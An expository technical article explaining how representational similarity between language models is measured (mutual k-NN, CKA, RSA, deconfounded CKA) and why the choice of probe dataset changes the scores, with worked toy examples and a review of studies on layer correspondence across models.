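# How the choice of input dataset changes measured similarity between language-model representations

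## How the similarity of two models' representations is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next in a passage. Between the input and the prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers compare across models to find out whether separately trained networks organise language in similar ways. They usually feed the same set of texts, called the probe dataset, to two models and record the numbers inside each. They then compute the models' representational similarity, a score for how similarly the two sets of numbers are arranged. The score depends on the texts as well as the models, so the same pair can score differently on news articles, film reviews, exam questions and random strings.

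Much of the interest in these scores comes from a hypothesis that Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that neural networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that they get closer to it as they grow larger and more capable. Other researchers dispute this claim. Much of the evidence for it comes from similarity scores, so it matters what goes into them.

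### From a text to a vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's current vector and the vectors of other tokens in the text. These vectors are the model's activations. Their length, often several thousand numbers, is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and Google's Gemma-2-9B has 42. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and record their activations.

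At each layer, a language model produces one activation vector per token, so longer texts have more activations. To compare whole texts, researchers pool each text's activations into a single vector. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's activation. In most current language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the final token's activation can reflect the entire text. Mean pooling averages the activations of all the tokens.

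Some studies represent a text by its last token, while others average over its tokens. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) and *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) used the last token. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) averaged over tokens, mostly at the second-to-last layer. The choice can affect the measured similarity. When Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models, averaging over tokens gave a clear signal of alignment, but using only the last token did not give a strong one.

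Pooling gives each text one vector per layer, which is the text's representation at that layer. Stacking the vectors of *n* texts gives a table *X* with *n* rows, one per text, and *d* columns, one per coordinate. The second model gives a table *Y* for the same texts in the same order.

### Why researchers compare relations among texts

Subtracting one table from the other does not work. The two models often differ in width, so their tables have different numbers of columns. Even at equal width, column 17 of one table does not correspond to column 17 of the other, because training starts from random numbers and nothing fixes which coordinate takes which role. Two networks' activations might differ only in the order or signs of their coordinates, and Wolfram and Schein treat such differences as trivial.

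Researchers must choose which differences between two representations to treat as trivial. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, lists the changes that various measures ignore: reordering the columns, rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points, multiplying every number by the same positive constant, and adding the same vector to every row. Some measures also ignore any invertible linear transformation, which can stretch the cloud in one direction and squash it in another. One argument for this is that the next layer of the network could undo the transformation and leave the output unchanged.

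*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that when a representation has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation gives the same result for any full-rank representation, meaning any table with linearly independent rows. To distinguish a model with several thousand coordinates from others using such a measure, the probe dataset would need more texts than the model has coordinates. The paper argued instead for measures that ignore rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling but depend on the relative size of different directions.

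Two models' representations can be compared through the relations among their inputs instead of through their coordinates. For each model, one computes how similar every text is to every other text, then compares the two tables. With *n* texts, each table has *n* rows and *n* columns whatever the width of the model, and entry (3, 8) refers to the same two texts in both. Similarly, two maps of a country can differ in scale and orientation, and so have different grid references, but still show the same relative distances between towns. Neuroscientists have also used this method. The 2013 review *Representational geometry* explains that comparing tables of dissimilarities removes the need to match single neurons in a brain with single units in a computer model.

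### Mutual k-NN, CKA and RSA

Mutual k-NN (for "*k* nearest neighbours") uses only the closest relations. For each text, one finds the *k* other texts whose representations lie nearest to it in the first model, does the same in the second, and takes the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. The score is the average share over all texts:

$$\text{mutual-}k\text{NN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

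Here $N_X(i)$ is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of text *i* in the first model, and $N_Y(i)$ is the set in the second. Nearness is often measured by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Wolfram and Schein give the example of an announcement of an ice-climbing course, from a sample of 2,048 web texts. Its ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and its ten at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven texts in common, so it scores 0.7 for that pair of layers. Many of the neighbours ended with a line inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter, and none were about climbing.

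The chance level of mutual k-NN is easy to derive. If the two representations were unrelated, the second model's *k* neighbours would be a random draw from the other *n* − 1 texts, and each of the first model's neighbours would have a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of being among them. The expected score is therefore

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

With *k* = 10 and *n* = 2,048, the score expected by chance is 10/2,047, or about 0.005. Averaging over so many texts keeps chance scores close to this value, and Wolfram and Schein calculate that a score much above 0.02 would be astronomically improbable by chance. A score of 0.3 is well below the maximum of 1 but about sixty times the chance level. However, a habit of web publishing, like the line about Twitter, is enough to raise a score above chance.

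Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all pairs of texts. The linear version, which is the common one, first subtracts from each column its average over the texts. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula seems to compare columns, but Kornblith and colleagues point out an identity that brings the texts back in. Let $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$ be the two tables of inner products between texts, an inner product being large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The numerator is then equal to

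$$\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

so one multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator removes the effect of overall scale. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

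CKA counts every pair of texts, so agreement about unrelated texts also raises the score. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend towards alignment when they used CKA. They switched to mutual k-NN, reasoning that the exact similarity between, say, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected CKA of two unrelated representations is above zero and rises with the ratio of width to number of inputs. A CKA of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the width and the number of inputs.

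The third measure, representational similarity analysis or RSA, comes from neuroscience. It starts from distances, usually one minus the correlation between two texts' vectors:

$$D^X_{ij}=1-\text{corr}(x_i,x_j),\qquad \text{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S\big(D^X_{ij},\,D^Y_{ij}\big)\ \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

$\rho_S$ is the Spearman correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank before correlating. RSA is high when texts that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other, whatever the actual distances. With 2,048 texts there are 2,096,128 pairs to rank, and in most of them the two texts are not close neighbours.

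Two other measures fit a map from one model's representations to the other's. Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections, and measures how far apart the two sets of representations remain after the best fit. Linear predictivity allows any linear map and measures how well the mapped representations match the other model's.

These measures can give very different scores to the same pair of representations. Wu and Khosla built a toy case with 20 points in five classes. When they moved the classes around but kept the arrangement inside each one, a version of RSA restricted to near neighbours gave a perfect 1.00, while ordinary RSA gave 0.14. When they kept the classes in place and shuffled the points within each one, the restricted version gave −0.16 and ordinary RSA gave 0.93.

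### Affinity matrices and diagonal structure

So far the comparison has been between one layer of one model and one layer of another. An affinity matrix holds the scores for all such combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B it is a grid of 32 by 42, or 1,344 scores. A much smaller, invented case shows what to look for. Suppose model P has three layers and model Q has six, and the mutual k-NN scores are these:

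| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| P2 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| P3 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The high scores run from the top left to the bottom right. P's first layer is most similar to Q's first two, its middle layer to Q's middle two, and its last layer to Q's last two. This pattern is called diagonal structure. The most similar layers are at proportionally similar depths, so layer 16 of a 32-layer model would correspond to layer 21 of a 42-layer one. A grid with 0.28 in every cell would have the same average but no diagonal structure, because P's early layers would be no more similar to Q's early layers than to Q's later ones.

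Wolfram and Schein measured this pattern among 24 open-weight models. If the deeper model has *n* layers and the shallower one *m*, they counted layer *i* of the deeper and layer *j* of the shallower as lying on the diagonal when *j* ≤ *i* ≤ *j* + *n* − *m*. They then compared the average score on this band with the average off it. In the invented grid, the twelve cells on the band average 0.34 and the other six average 0.16. Neighbouring layers produce similar activations, so neighbouring cells are not independent evidence, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the significance of the gap between the two averages. To allow for this, they also cut the grids into small blocks and reassembled them at random, which keeps the local smoothness but destroys the large-scale pattern. They then checked how often the scrambled grids had as large a gap.

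Other researchers reduce the grid to a single score, which also depends on the method they use. Huh and colleagues took the highest score in the grid. Gröger and colleagues object that the highest score rises by chance as the number of layer pairs grows, which inflates the scores of deep models. Potter and colleagues mainly averaged the whole grid of CKA scores. With averaging, a model can score below 1 against itself because its layers differ from each other. On a sample of Wikipedia text, Microsoft's phi-4 had a similarity of only 0.92 with itself.

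### The probe dataset as a third argument

Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function, a rule *f* that assigns a vector to any possible input. It is natural to read a similarity score as a fact about two such functions, *f* and *g*. No formula above takes in the functions whole, however. Each works on the tables *X* and *Y*, which hold the values of *f* and *g* on the *n* texts that somebody picked. Written out in full, the score is

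$$s(f,\,g;\,\mathcal{D})$$

with the probe dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as a third argument beside the two models. Wolfram and Schein carry the dataset in their symbol for mutual k-NN and note that affinity matrices inherit the dependence. Most papers leave it out of the notation.

Each measure uses the input dataset differently. Mutual k-NN draws neighbours from the dataset, so in a collection of film reviews, the nearest neighbour of a review can only be another review. CKA subtracts the dataset's average representation from each vector and sums over pairs of texts in the dataset. RSA ranks the distances between texts in the dataset, so the same two sentences can rank as far apart in one collection and close together in another, even though their vectors haven't changed. Procrustes distance and linear predictivity fit a map between the two models' representations of the texts in the dataset, and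 a map that fits one set of texts may not fit another.

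## Why a similarity score depends on the inputs

Some of a similarity score's dependence on its probe dataset follows from algebra alone, and two very small models are enough to show it. Suppose that three numbers, or features, describe every text: how technical its topic is, how positive its tone is and how formal its wording is. Model *f* outputs the topic and the tone. Model *g* outputs the topic and the formality. Both are linear, meaning that each multiplies a text's three numbers *x* by a fixed matrix, so *f*(*x*) = *Ax* and *g*(*x*) = *Bx* with

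$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

### The same two models on two datasets

Let *Z* be the table of features for all *n* texts, after subtracting each feature's average. The models' representations are then $X=ZA^{\top}$ and $Y=ZB^{\top}$. The covariance matrix of the dataset, $S=Z^{\top}Z/n$, holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and, in its other cells, the extent to which two features rise and fall together. In the formula for linear CKA that Kornblith and colleagues use, $X^{\top}Y$ becomes $nASB^{\top}$, the factors of *n* cancel, and the result is

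$$\text{CKA}(f,g;S)=\frac{\|ASB^{\top}\|_F^2}{\|ASA^{\top}\|_F\,\|BSB^{\top}\|_F}$$

The models enter through *A* and *B*, and the dataset enters only through *S*. If the three features are uncorrelated, with variances $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the formula shrinks to

$$\frac{v_1^2}{\sqrt{v_1^2+v_2^2}\,\sqrt{v_1^2+v_3^2}}$$

In an encyclopedia, topic varies a lot, while tone and formality vary little. If the variances of topic, tone and formality are 3, 1 and 1, the similarity score is 9/(√10 × √10), or 0.9. In a collection of film reviews, topic hardly varies, but tone and formality do. If the variances are 1, 3 and 3, the score for the same two models is 1/(√10 × √10), or 0.1. The calculation squares the variances, so a feature with three times the variance of another gets nine times the weight.

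A dataset in which topic, tone and formality have equal variances gives a score of 0.5, but this is not the true similarity, because it still depends on the choice of dataset. That choice is not neutral either, since whether the variances are equal depends on the units used to measure each property.

Mutual k-NN and RSA have no formula this simple, but the inputs affect them in a similar way. In the encyclopedia, both models place texts near each other mainly when their topics are close. Among the film reviews, a review's nearest neighbours are mostly reviews with a similar tone in *f* and a similar formality in *g*.

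The choice of dataset doesn't affect linear CKA when two models' outputs differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale, because the score is then always 1. For linear models, a score of exactly 1 on one dataset also implies a score of 1 on every dataset, provided that every feature varies in the first dataset and none is an exact combination of the others. A score of 0.9 can change from one dataset to another, as the film reviews show.

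### What carries over to neural networks

A language model is not a single matrix, and only part of the argument applies to it. For any two models, linear CKA is still a ratio of covariances:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|C_{fg}\|_F^2}{\|C_{ff}\|_F\,\|C_{gg}\|_F}$$

Here $C_{fg}$ contains the covariances between the coordinates of *f*'s representations and those of *g*'s, computed over the probe dataset. The score therefore still depends mostly on whatever makes the representations vary most on that dataset.

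When models are nonlinear, the covariances of their representations can't generally be calculated from the covariance matrix of the inputs. Take two models with a single number as input, *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = |*x*|. The inputs −1, −1 and 2 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, and the CKA of the two models on them is 1. The inputs −√3, 0 and √3 have the same mean and variance, but the CKA on them is 0. A perfect score on one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on another, even when the two datasets have the same mean and variance.

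*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) measured the effect of input choice for speech, where an independent standard exists. Phoneticians can place vowels on a two-dimensional map using the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, and the study scored 27 representations of speech by how closely their arrangement of vowels matched that map. Pretrained speech and audio models scored 0.0545 higher than simple spectral features. But when the researchers drew five English vowel categories at random, and then another five, the two estimates of this gap differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the gap itself. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the gap by only 0.005. These figures do not transfer to language models, because the study compared models with an acoustic map rather than with each other. The reasoning still applies,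 however, because researchers choose the inputs before they apply any measure, so a better measure cannot undo that choice.

### Inputs that already resemble one another

In the example with topic, tone and formality, the score changes because the models use different features. Scores can also be high when the models have learned nothing. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, traced this to similarities among the inputs. For example, two photographs of a white aeroplane against a blue sky have similar pixels, so a network's first layers usually give them similar representations, whatever its parameters are. When two networks both do this, their tables of similarities both resemble the table for the raw inputs, and therefore each other.

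Two linear models can have a high CKA without any training. If *A* has many rows of random numbers, $A^{\top}A$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the model's table of inner products, $ZA^{\top}AZ^{\top}$, is close to a multiple of $ZZ^{\top}$, the table for the inputs. The same holds for any other large random matrix *B*. The two models have a CKA near 1 because both roughly preserve the arrangement of the inputs.

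Cui and colleagues proposed a corrected measure, deconfounded CKA or dCKA, which subtracts this shared arrangement before comparing the models. It begins with three tables of inner products between inputs: $K^0$ for the raw inputs, $K^f$ for the first model's representations and $K^g$ for the second's. For each model, a regression finds the multiple of the input table that best fits the model's table, and one subtracts it:

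$$\alpha_f=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^0_{ij}K^f_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2},\qquad D^f=K^f-\alpha_f K^0$$

The remainder $D^f$ holds the similarities between inputs that the raw inputs do not account for. CKA requires a table of inner products, which has no negative eigenvalues (an eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one of the table's independent directions). The subtraction can create negative eigenvalues, so the method sets them to zero and rescales what is left. The dCKA score is the ordinary CKA between the two cleaned tables. Deconfounded RSA subtracts distances in the same way but needs no cleaning, because it only ranks the resulting distances.

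The paper's main illustration used the first layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and 20 small images from CIFAR-10. To make random networks, the researchers added heavy noise to every parameter of a trained one. For comparison, they used a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and a copy of it fine-tuned (trained further) on CIFAR-10.

| Pair of networks | CKA | dCKA |
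|---|---|---|
| Two random ResNets | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned ResNets | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Ordinary CKA gave the random pair a higher score than the related pair, and the correction reversed the order. That comparison used only twenty images, but a larger test on the full CIFAR-10 test set also favored the correction. The researchers compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks. Averaged over the network's eight blocks of layers, the share was 24% with CKA and 50% with dCKA. For RSA, the correction raised the share from 2% to 25%. The gain came from the early blocks. In the last four, no trained pairs scored clearly above the random pairs on either measure, with or without the correction. Cui and colleagues suggest that networks trained on different classes of image do differ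 in these blocks, but also that subtracting a multiple of the input table may be too crude for deep layers, where many nonlinear steps separate the representation from the input.

One of their experiments used XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 100 languages, with more data in English than in any other. They fine-tuned it to judge the similarity of sentences in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, then compared each fine-tuned model with the original, using test sentences in the language of fine-tuning. They expected the model to change least for the languages most like English, and measured closeness to English by how poorly a small classifier distinguished the two sets of sentences. The rank correlation between closeness and CKA was −0.23, the opposite of what they expected, but with dCKA it was 0.72. They argue that CKA had been high for Russian because the Russian sentences produced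 similar representations in both models. This is weak evidence, since it covers only four languages and assumes that fine-tuning on a more distant language must change a model more. But it does point to a problem with comparing model pairs using a different probe dataset for each pair, which is that differences between the models can't be separated from differences between the datasets.

### Features that occur together

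Inputs can resemble each other in ways that their pixels or characters don't show. Klabunde and colleagues' survey lists several ways inputs can distort a similarity score, including the number of inputs and the shared low-level structure that dCKA is meant to correct for. Two texts can share such structure merely by ending in the same character. The survey also describes experiments in which Dujmović and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures where a single pixel indicated the correct class. The location of these pixels affected the RSA scores between the resulting models and one trained on ordinary pictures.

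Features that tend to appear together cause a subtler problem. In the survey's example, photographs of faces usually contain both hair and eyes. One model might represent a face only by its hair and another only by its eyes, but their CKA similarity can still be high on ordinary photographs because the two features are usually present or absent together.

The covariance formula shows how large this effect can be. Return to the film reviews, where the variances are (1, 3, 3) and the score is 0.1. Suppose now that tone and formality are correlated, perhaps because the enthusiastic reviewers on a site also write more casually. If the correlation is *r*, the score becomes

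$$\frac{1+9r^2}{10}$$

When the correlation between tone and formality is 0.9 or −0.9, the score is 0.83. When the correlation is perfect, the score is 1, even though *f* still doesn't use formality and *g* doesn't use tone. The score for the same models would fall again on a site where casual reviews were as likely to be hostile as friendly.

Jones and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, tested this by generating artificial images that gave one model the same representations as the original photographs did. If that model uses only hair, such an image must have the right hair but can have any eyes. On these images, the similarity to the second model dropped sharply, so the high score on natural photographs had come partly from hair and eyes occurring together in them. That score is hard to call simply wrong, because both models sort faces in much the same way as long as hair and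 eyes occur together, but it doesn't show that they use the same features to do so.

### Symmetries in the inputs

Inputs can also make equivalent models look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies datasets with a symmetry. A dataset has a symmetry if some transformation, such as rotating every image by the same angle, leaves the dataset as a whole unchanged.

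The simplest case is a network of four artificial neurons that encodes a direction on a circle. Each neuron has a preferred direction, 90° from the next. A neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The set of four can start at any angle. In one network the neurons might point to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and in another to 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. A simple linear readout can recover every input direction perfectly from either network.

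Suppose a researcher probes two networks with the directions 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. In the first network, each probe activates its own neuron, so the inner product of any two probes is zero. In the second, each probe activates two neurons and shares one with each neighbouring probe, so neighbouring probes have an inner product of 0.5. The CKA between the two networks is √(2/3), or about 0.82, even though both networks can do the same things.

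The difference disappears when all the probes lie between 45° and 90°. In that range, every input activates the same two neurons within a given network, so the inner product of two representations is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. The networks therefore have identical tables, and their CKA is 1. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the choice of test stimuli can mask or exaggerate the effect.

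The same thing happened in 1,000 small networks trained to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the CKA between two networks fell steeply as the offset between their sets of preferred angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The offset was not clearly related to how well a network reconstructed the images. The effect shrinks when many neurons with broad preferences cover the circle, so it may be small in large networks, although training can leave only a few of their neurons effectively active. The paper did not test language models, and text has no obvious counterpart to rotating a picture.

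Two related results do not rely on a symmetry. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with several linear layers, in which many parameter settings compute the same function. They showed that RSA reliably reflects the function only if further constraints on the network force a unique table of similarities. Without such constraints, RSA scores between networks that compute the same function vary unpredictably. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) splits the table into a core determined by the task and a part irrelevant to it, and shows that the irrelevant part can dominate raw RSA, with analogous results for linear CKA. By the covariance formula, the irrelevant part should affect the score more when the dataset's inputs vary mostly in ways that do not matter to the task.

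### How much a correction can remove

In the case that Cui and colleagues started from, the dependence on inputs is largely a nuisance that a better formula could remove. Two random networks should not score as more similar than a network and its fine-tuned copy, and in their illustration dCKA ranked the pairs sensibly.

dCKA does not, however, change the scores for the two linear models. In the encyclopedia, the table for *f* contains the parts due to topic and tone, and the input table contains those and a part due to formality. The regression gives $\alpha_f$ = (9 + 1)/(9 + 1 + 1), or 10/11. Subtracting 10/11 of the input table leaves one eleventh of the topic and tone parts, and a negative formality part, which the next step sets to zero. The result is the original table divided by 11, and CKA ignores scale. The same happens to *g*, so the corrected score is still 0.9 for the encyclopedia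 and 0.1 for the film reviews. dCKA also does not deal with symmetries in general. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that when rotation leaves the similarities among the inputs unchanged, the correction subtracts the same table from both networks, and the difference between them remains.

Cui and colleagues' own experiments show that similarity scores still depend on the inputs after the correction. They made six copies of a trained ResNet with increasing amounts of noise in the parameters, so that each copy should be less similar to the original than the one before. They checked how often the scores put neighbouring copies in the right order by a clear margin. When the scores came from different samples of one kind of image, the order was right in 65% of cases with CKA and 80% with dCKA. When they came from 19 kinds of corrupted image, such as blurred or low-contrast ones, it was right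 in 18% with CKA and 29% with dCKA. The correction raised the success rate in both settings but did not narrow the gap between them, which was 47 percentage points with CKA and 51 with dCKA.

A dataset does not always shift every score by the same amount, and uneven shifts are harder to correct. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, every representation's score rose, but the six weakest gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03.

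Another approach is to choose a measure that is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation of the representations, such as canonical correlation analysis. It finds the combinations of coordinates in the two models that correlate most strongly, and gives each such pair equal weight however much it varies. For *f* and *g*, the correlation is 1 for the topic and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 on both the encyclopedia and the reviews. This removes the effect of the variances but not the effect of features that occur together, since any correlation between tone and formality still raises the average. Kornblith and colleagues also object that such measures need more inputs than the representations have coordinates.

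The input table is also harder to define for text. Images come as grids of pixel values, which one can compare directly, but a language model receives text as a list of token numbers, which are arbitrary labels. One could count shared words or characters, or use another model to measure similarity of meaning, and each choice would subtract something different. Subtracting similarity of meaning could also remove much of what a researcher wants to study, because a good language model should represent two texts about the same event similarly. Cui and colleagues accept a version of this point, saying that in some neuroscience applications the structure of the inputs is worth keeping, and that ordinary CKA remains meaningful when all the comparisons use a single domain.

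No correction will remove all dependence on the inputs, because the models' representations are more similar on some inputs than on others. *f* and *g* represent topic similarly and everything else differently, so a high score on the encyclopedia and a low score on the reviews are both accurate. Giving one number for the pair requires deciding how much topic, tone and formality should count, and choosing a probe dataset is one way to decide.

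## Web text, film reviews, encyclopedia entries and books

Real collections of text differ in many features at once, so no short formula predicts how similar two language models' representations will be on them. Wolfram and Schein measured this similarity for 24 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. They came from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the makers of the Falcon series. Sixteen were base models, trained only to predict text, and eight were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow instructions. All but one were transformers, the standard design, in which a token's vector can draw directly on those of all earlier tokens. The exception, Falcon Mamba, is a state-space model, which compresses the earlier text into a running state of fixed size.

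The main probe dataset was 2,048 passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. For each passage, Wolfram and Schein recorded the last token's activation at every layer of every model, and they scored pairs of layers by mutual k-NN with *k* = 10. The 24 models have 1,010 layers in total, which gives about 485,000 pairs of layers from different models. Some of the models are versions of one another (three, for example, are Llama models with 70 billion parameters), so they are not 24 independent cases.

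### Neighbours that change with depth

The ice-climbing announcement illustrates the paper's two main claims. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven of its neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma share six, all different from the earlier seven, so each model's ten neighbours at the later layer can include at most four of those seven.

Wolfram and Schein claim that a text's neighbours change from layer to layer within a model, and that a text has roughly the same neighbours at corresponding depths in different models. If the neighbours stayed the same at every depth, the agreement between models might come from some obvious property of the texts that any representation would preserve. If the neighbours changed differently in each model, the changes might be arbitrary. Wolfram and Schein conclude that models pass through a sequence of arrangements of the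 texts, and that different models largely share this sequence.

The first claim depends partly on the measure. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) used CKA to compare the layers within each of 13 models, including four from Alibaba's newer Qwen3 series. Adjacent layers formed blocks in which all the layers were similar to each other, but early layers were also similar to late ones, so CKA similarity doesn't simply fall as layers get further apart. This is compatible with Wolfram and Schein's result, because early and late layers can arrange the texts in broadly similar ways even if each text's ten nearest neighbours differ.

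### Testing for the diagonal

Wolfram and Schein compared the average scores on and off the diagonal band. An ordinary t-test gave a p-value of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ for every pair of models. They also used a more cautious test, called a block bootstrap, in which they made 100,000 scrambled versions of each grid from 5-by-5 blocks drawn at random with replacement. Its p-value is the share of scrambled grids in which the gap between the two averages is at least as large as in the real grid.

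For most pairs of models, none of the scrambled grids had a gap that large. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.00484 (484 of 100,000 grids). With 10-by-10 blocks, which preserve smoothness over longer distances, the largest p-value was 0.0154. The claim is that *every* pair has diagonal structure, so the largest p-value applies to the whole claim and needs no correction for the number of pairs.

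The meaning of a significant result depends on the depths of the two models. If the deeper one has *n* layers and the shallower one *m*, the band contains *m*(*n* − *m* + 1) cells. For two 32-layer models, the band is only the main diagonal, which is 3% of the grid. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B it is 26%, and the two pairs of layers in the ice-climbing example lie at its edge. For the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B and an 80-layer Llama, it is 81%. The only cells off the band are then in two corners of the grid, where one model's early layers are compared with the other's late layers. For this pair, a higher average on the band shows little more than that early layers differ from late ones.

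The positions of the highest scores are stronger evidence that layers match at proportional depths. For each layer of one model, Wolfram and Schein identified the most similar layer of the other, and the two were always at similar relative depths.

The bootstrap also shuffles cells rather than texts, so the p-values do not measure how much the grids would change with another 2,048 web pages or another kind of text.

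### Stretched and compressed layers

The correspondence between layers isn't exactly proportional. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller. The late layers were all fairly similar to one another, so the diagonal was less distinct there. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size need about 15 to 20 layers to parse their input, but that smaller models can compress the more abstract work that follows.

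In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ask whether deeper models compute things that shallow ones cannot, or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. Spreading would produce a stretched diagonal in the matrix of similarities between a shallow and a deep model's layers. But the diagonal doesn't rule out extra computation in the deeper model, since even the most similar layers share only some of their neighbours.

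In a later study, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict one model's last-token activations from another's. They used 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and trained on 1,030 conversations. To predict a layer of the target model, the network takes a weighted mix of the source model's layers. The weights, which are learned from the data, show which layers correspond and form a grid much like an affinity matrix.

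The learned weights broadly followed depth, but each target layer drew on several neighboring source layers. Sudakov and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that matches each target layer with the one source layer at the same relative depth. On a measure of how well the predicted activations retrieve the right ones, this rule scored 0.73 for models of comparable size, and the learned weights scored 0.83. When a smaller model predicted a larger one, the scores were 0.69 and 0.81. Proportional depth is therefore a good approximation, at least on conversational prompts. The weights may spread across neighboring layers partly because each transformer layer adds to the previous layer's vectors instead of replacing them, so adjacent layers contain much of the same information.

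### Agreement at different depths

On web text, Wolfram and Schein found that middle layers matched their counterparts in other models about as closely as early and late layers did. They had thought the first and last layers might match more closely, since the first are closest to the input and the last are closest to the prediction. They contrast their result with a 2020 study by John Wu, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues, which found that earlier layers were more similar across models than later ones.

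Other studies have found that agreement varies with depth, but in different ways. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared four small transformers and a state-space model on 160 short prose inputs they wrote. They averaged activations over tokens and correlated the models' tables of distances, as in RSA. The average correlation was 0.90 before the first layer, where the vectors depend only on which words the texts contain. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle layers and rose to 0.64 at the final layer. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) found the opposite pattern using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features. The features of two models overlapped most in the middle layers and much less in early and late ones.

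These results don't show that the texts caused the difference, because the studies also used different models, measures and ways of getting one vector per text. Isolating the effect of the texts requires keeping everything else the same, as Wolfram and Schein did when they repeated their comparison on other datasets.

### Film reviews, Wikipedia and books

The other natural datasets were IMDB film reviews, the lead paragraphs of Wikipedia's featured articles, and English and German texts from OPUS Books, a collection of books with their translations. Wolfram and Schein also used benchmark prompts and random strings, which produced different patterns.

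They report that the diagonal was generally present on other web text, with the film reviews as their example. All the reviews are about films, so the diagonal on OpenWebText is less likely to have come only from broad differences of subject, such as sport versus politics. Wu and Khosla, who compared one layer per model, found similar results on two other web collections, DCLM and FineWeb.

The evidence for the Wikipedia paragraphs and for each language of the books consists of heat maps, which are affinity matrices with colours in place of numbers. The appendix has one set of heat maps for each dataset, covering all the models. A second set stretches every grid into a square, so that matches between layers at the same relative depth fall on the diagonal even when the models have different numbers of layers. Readers can look for a diagonal in these images, but the images come without average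 scores or a significance test. Readers therefore cannot establish from them, for example, that a diagonal is weaker on books than on web text by more than the variation between two samples of the same kind.

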